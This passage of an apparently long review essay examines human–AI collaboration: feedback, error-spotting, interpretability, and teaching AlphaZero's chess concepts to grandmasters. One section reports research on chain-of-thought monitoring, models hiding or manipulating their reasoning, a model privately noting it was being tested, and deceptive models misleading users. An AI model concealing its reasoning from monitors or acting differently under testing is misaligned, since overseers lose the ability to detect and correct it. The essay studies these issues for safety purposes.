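Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. That is plausible, but the true effect behind the positive estimate could still be zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else that distinguishes the ten studies could be responsible. The effect did keep the same direction when the researchers added each of the meta-analysis's other variables in turn.

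Bansal and colleagues' experiment is one of the ten, but it does not fit the inference well. Its participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and they achieved synergy both with and without explanations. However, the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to theirs, which makes synergy easier. Despite the feedback, participants did worse than people working alone on all 23 of the AI's mistakes.

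In *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002). Synergy can still be negative, because the two measures use different baselines. Suppose a person scores 60 alone and the AI scores 80. With the AI's answers she scores 68, and with its explanations as well she scores 72. The explanations have raised augmentation from eight points to twelve, but she is still eight points below the AI. An explanation that merely persuades her to follow the AI would have this effect whenever the AI is the stronger partner, but it could lower her score if she were the stronger one.

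The two reviews also cover different kinds of AI. Unlike a highlighted phrase, a language model like those tested in *AutoAnalysis* can answer follow-up questions about its explanation. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the press release for Berger and colleagues' paper, it is still an open question whether the findings apply to generative AI.

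### Knowing where the system errs

Feedback can teach people how often the system is right overall and, separately, what kinds of cases it gets wrong. Both are part of a person's *mental model* of the system, a working picture of what information it has, what it can do and where it fails.

Bansal's participants seem mostly to have learned an overall level of trust in the AI. One tried its advice for a few rounds and gave up on it after two wrong answers. Another got several items wrong alone and then followed the AI every time. Both were using an AI that was 84% accurate. Trusting every answer equally, whether a lot or a little, doesn't help a person separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

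Some participants used a finer rule, trusting the AI only when its confidence was above a threshold, typically between 80% and 90%. The researchers tested a display based on the same idea. When the AI's confidence was below its median, the display also showed the case for the other answer. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

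The counts suggest why. In each set of 50 reviews, the half where the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight mistakes, so low confidence was a good guide to where the mistakes were. But the AI was right on the other 18 of those 25 reviews. A person who doubted the AI in that half still had to work out the answer, and would often have done better to accept the AI's.

In the bird-identification experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, by contrast, the warnings identified two groups of pictures on which the AI was right only three times in ten. A person with ordinary eyesight who takes a moment to compare the woodpeckers should overrule the AI on most of those pictures. A mental model of the system is therefore useful when it identifies cases where the person is more likely to be right than the system, and low confidence alone may not do that. There is little direct evidence that this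 kind of knowledge helps, and it comes from work in which the AI was the weaker partner. The evidence that it helps to infer what an AI knows is broader but correlational. Neither kind of knowledge involves learning how the system reasons, which is a separate question.

Without such a map, people are likely to rely on their own sense of what is difficult. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier research in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. That inference makes sense for a human colleague, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra, but it is less reliable for an AI. In the ChatBench data, a question's difficulty for people correlated with the model's performance at −0.58 for Llama and only −0.40 for GPT-4o. Two models can't establish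 a trend, but if the correlation keeps weakening as models improve, people's intuitions about where an AI will fail will become less useful just as its failures become harder to find.

### When errors are rare or hard to recognise

People can learn a system's overall accuracy quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model within a few rounds. Learning where a system errs takes much longer, because only its errors show this. A person needs about 100 cases to see ten mistakes by a system that is 90% accurate, 1,000 if it is 99% accurate and 10,000 if it is 99.9% accurate. In an experiment with 30 questions, a participant would see about three mistakes by the first system and probably none by the other two.

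Sorting disagreements also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the person in the table of 100 questions sorts them as well as the ChatBench participants did, choosing correctly about 73.5% of the time whether she or the AI is right. With a 90%-accurate AI, she catches about six errors and rejects about five right answers, so the pair scores 91, one point more than the AI alone. With a 99%-accurate AI and the same skill, she catches less than one error and still rejects about five right answers, so the pair scores 94, five points less than the AI alone. She could avoid this loss by overruling the AI much less often, but she could add at most one point, because the AI makes only one error.

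That point may still be worth having if the errors are disastrous. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, she needs to be right in only one override out of 21. But people are bad at watching for rare events. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Majority voting did not help, because if each person misses a target more than half the time, a majority is even more likely to miss it. If the same holds for checking an AI's answers, which is an extrapolation, reviewers of a 90%-accurate system would already miss more than half of its errors.

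Organisations can help users deal with rare errors. A developer can test a system on thousands of cases, group the failures and warn users about the patterns, as in the bird experiment, so that users don't have to discover them alone. It can also send people a selection of doubtful answers in which errors are more common than usual. People who label images miss fewer targets when targets are more frequent, so this may help reviewers stay alert as well as save them time.

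Errors that people can't recognise are a more serious obstacle. People mostly ask language models about things they don't know, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out, and they may wait a long time to learn whether financial or career advice was any good. Without feedback, experience may teach them very little. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* received AI recommendations but never found out the correct answers, and they showed no overall sign of learning.

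Worse, people may supply the feedback themselves and get it wrong. Suppose a system is 90% accurate and its user recognises half of its mistakes. It will look 95% accurate to her, because she counts every error she misses as a success. She will notice only the kinds of mistake she already knows how to spot, so she won't learn about the failures she most needs to know about. More practice won't correct this. Someone has to find the missed errors another way, such as by waiting for the outcome, running an independent test or checking the work in smaller pieces, before anyone can learn to expect them.

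## Whether people must first understand how the system reasons

A person who cannot spot a system's errors in its answers might look for them in its reasoning. The claim about preferred reasoning structures goes much further, because it makes learning how a system reasons a condition of working with it at all. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems more capable than people reason in their own way, using concepts or steps that people do not share.
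2. People can collaborate usefully with a system only if they share its reasoning.
3. So people must learn how the system reasons before they can collaborate usefully with it.

It doesn't quite follow that people must first understand how the system reasons. A French engineer and a Japanese engineer need a common language, but either could learn the other's, or they could hire an interpreter. Likewise, a system could work in human terms when it has a human partner, or separate software could translate for it. Anyone who argues that people must understand the system first has to rule out both possibilities.

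### Who holds the claim

Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print, though several writers have defended something like a part of it.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the first premise in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and they call these *xeno-representations*. This claim is stronger than saying that models have surprising thoughts, since people can usually understand a surprising thought once someone explains it. But on their account, researchers wouldn't need to understand a xeno-representation to locate it, measure when it is active and test what happens when they alter it.

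In *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay on AI in science, the computational biologist Matthew Carter comes close to the second premise when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". But he is writing about interpreting the discoveries, and he sets aside the separate problem of what happens inside the model that made them.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that organisations keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully set limits on the behaviour of an opaque system. This claim concerns what organisations will permit, and better testing might satisfy them just as well as better understanding would. A reader could agree with all three works and still reject the conclusion that people must first understand how the system reasons.

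### Whether stronger systems reason in their own way

On everyday problems, people and language models often fail in the same places. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios and asked them to choose between two completions. In one scenario, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models both do well on that. When the soup is on the table instead, the right answer is "colder", and both often miss it. People averaged 71% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors.

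The scenarios fell into 11 categories, each with one version that asked for an outcome and another that asked for a cause. That makes 22 average scores for people and 22 for each model. The averages for the model gemma-4-12b correlated very highly with those for people (0.89).

This is weaker evidence against the first premise than it sounds. Gemma-4-12b was the best match to people among the 46 models, and averaging over whole categories hides disagreement on individual questions, where the match was only moderate. It also scored 61%, so it was less capable than the participants on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the participants, and their answers resembled people's less. Part of that difference may arise because a model that gets nine questions in ten right makes few errors to compare with people's. Even so, the claim is about stronger systems, and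 in this study those systems resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did still help predict which questions people would find hard.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' neurons. Some responded mainly to the particular content of a scenario (soup, Chicago, a painting) and others to its abstract structure. The content neurons were disproportionately responsible for the models' resemblance to people. The researchers infer that people, too, rely heavily on matching patterns. They showed this experimentally in the models by altering neurons, but their evidence for people is behavioural.

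Similar answers can also come from different processing. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people and models rate how natural a sentence sounds. After reading another passage, people rated bad sentences a little higher and good ones a little lower. A picture had hardly any such effect on them, apparently because people find a picture easier to ignore. Models that handle images did show the effect after a picture, even though the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's when there was no picture.

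Lappin's review suggests that memory explains some of the differences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to remember that "holds" belongs to "the man" and "are" to "the keys". People lose track as such sentences get more deeply nested. A large model that saw two worked examples first did better than people on almost all of them. A system with a better memory can do things that people can't, but people may still be able to understand its steps, just as anyone can work out on paper which verb goes with which noun.

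In research described by Scientific American, leading models judged the reliability of news headlines and had to state their criteria. Even when they reached the same verdicts as people, their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts and past events. But a model's stated justification may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the experiment is better evidence that models and people explain their verdicts differently than that they reason differently.

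Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that a model could have concepts beyond human reach. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but if a model's internal state could vary continuously, there would be a larger infinity of ways to sort its states into groups, so most of those ways could never be described. That is correct, but it applies equally to the readings of an ideal thermometer, which nobody thinks has alien concepts. A model on a real computer has a finite number of states, so someone could in principle describe any group of them by listing its members, though the list might be extremely long. The important question is whether a trained model *uses* a distinction that people can't grasp, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can answer it. Grandmasters have learned some unfamiliar concepts from a chess program, so a concept can be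 new to people without being beyond their reach.

Measurements therefore support a mild form of the first premise, that models process some things differently from people. The claim that these differences grow as systems become more capable is an extrapolation from a few models, and the claim that stronger systems use concepts people cannot learn is speculative.

### Whether people can read the reasoning

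Anyone who wanted to learn how a model prefers to reason would probably start with its *chain of thought*, the text it writes as it works towards an answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why this text might be candid. OpenAI has tried to reward models for the results of their reasoning without judging the reasoning itself, so a model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring these chains for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

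Pachocki now says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. He gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the line between supervised behaviour and unsupervised reasoning blurs.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
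- Models are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

Skipped steps may be the easiest of these problems for someone working with a model to handle. If a model jumps from step three to step seven of a proof, its partner can ask for the missing steps or work them out, and can check them without knowing whether they match what happened inside the model. A chain of thought that doesn't show the real grounds for a recommendation is worse, because a reader could check every line and still misunderstand why the model made the recommendation.

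Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives evidence that models are writing down less of their thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

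*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that long training on hard problems could move chains of thought away from readable English. Models already use some words in odd ways, though it is unclear how much this hinders readers. The talk also warns that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks nice can make the reasoning less revealing.

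Training a chain of thought to suit its readers makes it more like any other explanation written for people, and it then reveals less about how the model would reason without that training. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, but also to stop rivals from training their own models on the text. So if the strong claim were true, developers may have the most reason to hide a model's reasoning from the people who would most need to learn it.

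The alternative is to look inside the model. For years, interpretability researchers hoped to break a neural network into parts they could understand and explain how those parts together produce its behaviour. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities from that goal to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

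Lindsey is more encouraging about translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. An *activation* is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at some point in its work. The researchers train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. When the researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model represented internally that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

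The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that merely looks like English. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of tool, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

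These translations can also be used to look for the concepts Pierucci and colleagues describe, since the words didn't convey whatever the second copy can't reconstruct. That remainder might contain an alien concept, but it would probably more often contain ordinary detail that didn't fit into a short description.

Some researchers think the field moved away from full explanation too soon. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts to save space, which would make single neurons almost useless for understanding a network. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was a misreading caused by ordinary faults in early models and by weak tools. In the last layer of one early image model, researchers could interpret almost no neurons. With routine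 improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons in language models are active in few situations, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will fire. Cammarata, who works with them at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents his wider argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, people may one day be able to follow a model's reasoning in detail. But following an argument takes much more than knowing what each neuron does, just as understanding a contract takes more than knowing every word in it.

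Nearly all this evidence comes from safety research on whether a monitor can catch a model misbehaving. Someone planning an experiment with a model needs to know other things, such as whether step four depends on an assumption she knows is false. A chain of thought could be inadequate for monitoring and still be good enough for her. Researchers have measured a decline in monitorability, but concluding that chains of thought are becoming less useful to collaborators is an extrapolation.

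### Whether useful work needs shared reasoning

The second premise is false if "usefully" means augmentation and "share its reasoning" means understanding how the model works. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review found augmentation in the average experiment with generative AI, even though nobody yet understands how a frontier language model reasons, including the people who built it. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that no one can fully understand a description of its overall behaviour.

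Someone defending the argument can change what counts as shared reasoning or what counts as useful collaboration. They could say that people already share enough of today's models' reasoning, because the models learned from human writing. That fits the similar errors that Studdiford and Lupyan found, but it gives up the first premise for present systems. Or they could say that useful collaboration means synergy, which is much rarer with a stronger system but still possible. The physical therapists who improved on a stronger AI did so by giving it feedback on the features of each patient's case. They and the AI had to have those features in common, which is much less than sharing a way of reasoning.

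The house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues comes close to testing whether people need to share a system's concepts. People gained at least as much from an AI that used features they could not interpret as from an equally accurate one that used only features they could. If shared concepts were necessary, the AI with uninterpretable features should hardly have helped. The result is evidence that they are not necessary, but only for a task in which a person can improve her estimate by moving it towards the AI's.

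People also depend on many things they can't explain. Carter's own example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. He adds that chess players trust engines whose choices make no sense to them. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation may be unable to follow the surgeon's reasoning, and relies on the surgeon's training and record, or on a second opinion.

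Swallowing a pill is arguably not collaboration. The patient contributes her consent and an account of her symptoms, and chess spectators contribute nothing. The players in the 2014 freestyle chess tournament are a better example, because they chose openings and directed their engines' search. To do that, they needed to know how engines behaved in certain positions, but not how an engine reached its evaluation.

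In reply to the metformin example, Carter argues that the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemistry and animal studies to clinical trials, so people understood its place in medicine even while its mechanism was obscure. An AI scientist might skip those steps, or describe its discovery in concepts nobody else uses. Laboratories, hospitals and regulators would then not know what to do with the discovery.

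How far this supports the second premise depends on what people have to understand. Suppose that an AI proposes a new heart drug.

| Question | Who needs an answer | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| What is the compound, and who should take how much of it? | Chemists, doctors and regulators | The AI's proposal, in ordinary terms |
| Does it work, and is it safe? | Regulators and patients | Clinical trials |
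| Why does it work? | Researchers who want to improve it | Laboratory research, perhaps decades later |
| How did the AI come to propose it? | Anyone who must rely on the proposal without a good test | Chains of thought and tools that look inside the model |

Carter is right about the first question, since nobody can manufacture or prescribe a drug without knowing what it is. But people have used metformin for generations with only a partial understanding of why it works. The strong claim is about how the AI found the drug, which doesn't affect the result of a clinical trial. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof without any information about how the AI found it.

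The lack of an explanation can still slow a discovery's acceptance. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths among new mothers in a Vienna hospital fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime. Many doctors rejected the practice, partly because he could not convincingly explain why it worked. Germ theory later provided an explanation. A better understanding of how Semmelweis thought would not have given doctors that explanation.

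Sometimes it does matter how the system reached its answer. If an AI proposes a thousand compounds and a laboratory can test only twenty, knowing what led to each proposal might help people choose among them. A record of which kinds of proposal had succeeded before might also help. Investigators also need to know how a model reasoned when something has gone wrong. Lindsey describes inquiries into incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers, that often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

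The hardest cases arise when nobody can test the result in time and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Pachocki warns that a model trained heavily to reach difficult goals can learn to bend well-intentioned thoughts to fit the goal. For example, a person relying on such a model for a long-term investment plan would have good reason to care how it arrived at the plan. But she needs to know whether the plan was dishonest or careless, and someone else could find that out for her, as shareholders rely on auditors without learning to audit.

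Carter's proposed remedy supports the same conclusion. He wants new AI systems to explain discoveries, and a "translation layer" between human and machine science, which would act like the interpreter in the example of the two engineers. Whether such interpreters will keep up is speculative. Carter thinks AI systems that work mainly with one another could change their concepts faster than people can follow. He cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which some agents abandoned English, though he admits it is closer to "AI slop" than to science.

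### Learning a model's ways through long use

A person can know how to work with something without having a theory of it. In *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus based a research plan on this kind of knowledge. They wanted to speed up AI safety research without handing it over to autonomous agents. A person would work closely with a *base model*, a language model trained to continue text but not further trained as an assistant. The person would keep control of the aims and overall direction, and the model would supply variety.

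janus's interface for this, called Loom, lets a model write several continuations of the same passage. The user picks one, edits it, or goes back and starts a new branch, so the text grows like a tree. After enough of this, the user is supposed to develop a feel for which openings lead somewhere and how to steer the model back when it wanders. This is probably the nearest thing to a practical case for the strong claim, because the person adapts to the model, and not the other way round.

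The evidence is an account by janus, included in the essay, of working this way. Nobody compared the results with those of a writer who used the same tool for an afternoon. That comparison matters because a branching interface would help even a beginner. Suppose one continuation in ten is good and the user can recognise a good one. Reading ten continuations instead of one raises the chance of finding a good one from 10% to 65%. If an experienced user could steer the model well enough to make one in five good, the chance would rise to 89%. Only the increase from 65% to 89% would come from knowing how the model behaves, and a user's own account can't separate it from the increase a beginner would also get.

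The calculation also assumes that the user can recognize a good continuation. That was reasonable for a researcher working with the base models of 2023, which were worse than their users at research. A user of a more capable system may be unable to tell the best continuation from one that merely reads well, so the case for cyborgism with such a system is an extrapolation.

The centaur chess and ChatBench results support a weaker version of the idea, since they suggest working with these systems is a separate skill. But much of that skill may be knowing what to ask and when to accept the answer, and the results don't show that it consists of understanding how a system reasons.

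Kees and janus recognised that a method for speeding up safety research could speed up AI development in general. Carter's essay raises a different objection. He thinks science is entering a phase in which people and AI work best together, but he expects it to be short. In chess, he says, a human partner "added nothing" after the program AlphaZero. The chess results aren't quite that clear, since some opening preparation still seemed to come from people. He also cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that systems that fully exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten those built around human intuition. If Carter is right, a person could spend years learning how an AI partner works, only to find that she no longer adds anything to its work.

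### An experiment that would test the claim

A fair test needs a task with several steps, an AI that does it better than the participants, and evidence that only the participants have. The task could be finding faults in a simulated power station. The AI reads the instruments, and the person can also question the staff, who notice smells and noises that no instrument detects. The simulation records the true fault, so scoring is easy.

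Before the trial, the researchers would have to check that the staff's reports contain useful information the AI lacks. Otherwise nobody could beat the AI, however well they understood it. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to five groups.

| Group | What participants get before and during the test |
|---|---|
| Answers | The AI's diagnosis only |
| Known failures | The diagnosis and a list of the kinds of fault it often gets wrong |
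| Explanations | The diagnosis and reasons written for people |
| Practice | The diagnosis, after 20 hours of working with the AI and learning the right answers |
| Model's reasoning | The same as the practice group, with part of the 20 hours spent on the AI's chains of thought and translations of its internal activity |

Participants would also take a test of understanding, in which they would see the AI's unfinished reasoning on a new fault and predict its next step. Without this test, a poor result for the last group might only mean that the lessons had failed.

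If the strong claim is true, only people who understand the AI's reasoning will do better than the AI alone. If the group with a list of known failures also beat the AI, while scoring no better than chance on the test of understanding, then understanding would not be necessary for this task. The last group might still do best, which would support the much weaker claim that understanding helps. If the practice group did just as well as the last group, the benefit would come from long use rather than from lessons about the AI's reasoning.

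To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups, the researchers would need about 175 people per group, or 875 across all five groups. That is large for an experiment with 20 hours of training, but detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would require only about 63 people per group.

A second version could test both premises together. The researchers would build two equally accurate AI systems, one trained to imitate the steps of human engineers and the other trained only on whether it found the fault. The strong claim implies that teaching people how the system reasons should help much more with the second system, because its steps are more likely to differ from a human engineer's.

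No experiment with present systems can settle what people will need when they work with far more capable ones, but repeating this experiment with each new generation of models would at least reveal a trend. If the group that studied the model's reasoning had a larger advantage each time, the strong claim would be a reasonable extrapolation rather than speculation. The researchers should also bring the same participants back each time, without new lessons, to find out whether what they learned about one model still helps with the next.

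## Systems that teach or adapt to a less capable partner

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people already adapt to AI systems, but the systems do not yet adapt to them. Developers could change that by building systems that teach their knowledge to people, or that adjust their actions and explanations to suit a less capable partner.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing itself. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure fell to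 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the human ones in a form the test couldn't detect.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to people. AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers define a concept as a direction v in the space of these lists, so that v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept.

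To find a concept, they took a position in which the search clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. The method favours directions in which most entries are zero. It also compares the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moments, so that fewer directions fit by accident.

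Many directions found this way describe something players already know, or something that applies to only one position. The researchers therefore narrowed the search:

- They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Whatever explains the disagreement is something the program learned late.
- They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
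- They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1%.

At those rates, fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would survive.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After seeing AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, they solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

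| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, but its own counts imply 9.) Altogether the players went from 25% correct to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, then retreated to e3 after a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. This detour, which looks like a wasted move, draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson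 and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the player seems to have learned from examples something nobody had managed to put into words.

It is uncertain how much the grandmasters learned. After the lesson, they solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, doing better on eight of 13 concepts and worse on two. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but the changes vary so much that it must be at least 0.3. The improvement would still be statistically significant (p of about 0.02 at best), but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears in the paper.

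There was also no control group, so the players might have improved on the second set of puzzles even without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. Or the lesson may only have taught them to try strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. It is still worth taking seriously, because their AI students trained on a concept also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than students trained on random positions did. Some of what they learned therefore wasn't specific to the concept. Teaching some grandmasters one concept and testing them on another would have helped separate learning the concept from more general improvement. The players also had a fixed time to study and might have learned more with longer.

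The study measured learning, not collaboration. The right answer was always AlphaZero's move, so even a player who learned everything would have nothing to add to AlphaZero. The lessons might help a player judge AlphaZero's suggestions or carry out its plans, but nobody tested this.

### Learning from Go programs

Professional Go players have learned from superhuman programs that were not designed to teach. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used such a program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than before.

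Choi, Kang and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of an AI Go program and found the largest improvement early in the game. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in professional Go. When a program scores the moves, players can also score higher by memorising what programs recommend, which is easiest early in the game. The rise in new moves is harder to explain as pure copying, although a move new to the human record may still have come from a program.

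The Go results also raise the question of whether the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study would have learned as much by spending the same hours on AlphaZero's ordinary games, without anyone first extracting concepts from its network. The study did not make that comparison.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn from examples because a board shows them everything they need. But someone talking with a language model may want to refer to one of its concepts mid-conversation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words to do this.

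Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. A model's notion of a good answer, for example, may overlap with ours without matching it. Using our word for the model's notion can lead us to assume that the two are the same, so a new word is a useful reminder that they may differ. One objection is that English can already describe anything, if necessary in a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time, and would have no easy way to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that understanding is impossible without them.

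The proposal includes a method for adding a word to a model's vocabulary. The method adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until prompts containing it produce the intended kind of answer. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In most of the tests so far, people have taught machines. In the original paper, Google's small model Gemma learned a new word for varied answers. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma nearly always said five or seven, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

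In one test, the researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had scored highly, then used it to ask for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe. Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying that recipes with hazardous ingredients could cause harm. The word therefore showed that Gemma rates refusals poorly. But the effect was small, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for "good" requests and 3.2 for "not good" ones.

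Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple properties, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the examples used to train the word. They also had Gemma describe what each word meant, and it described the word for wrong answers as "a digital shrug". They checked these descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the words, which moved Gemma 83% of the way. Gemma's first one-word synonyms moved it only 25% of the way.

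Some synonyms worked for reasons English speakers would be unlikely to guess. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Two models can apparently share a meaning that their users don't recognise. Someone who relied on the ordinary meaning of "lack" would have misunderstood Gemma's description of its own behaviour, and the researchers discovered the word's effect only by testing it in a prompt.

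These experiments measured how well a small model could be controlled, mostly using properties that people had chosen. A more complex word stood for a machine's preference, namely answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability. This work has not yet shown that anyone learned an unfamiliar concept from such a word or did a task better because of it.

### A model that keeps track of what its user knows

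Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach its user how it works, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. Over a conversation of many turns, the model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question. This would help the user build a better mental model of the system. They contrast this approach with the usual practice of inspecting a model's internals.

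In a chess example that extends the AlphaZero study, an AI tutor detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positional play. It picks a new concept just beyond what she can manage alone, designs puzzles around it and answers her questions as she works. The grandmasters in the study, however, saw fixed puzzles and could not ask AlphaZero how it would have replied to their own moves.

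The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. It acknowledges that a model may not know why it behaves as it does, so its lessons about itself could be wrong. A deceptive model could also mislead its student, which is why Kim and colleagues prefer inspection for high-stakes safety work. As a cross-check, they suggest that researchers alter a model's internal activity while asking it to explain what changed, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

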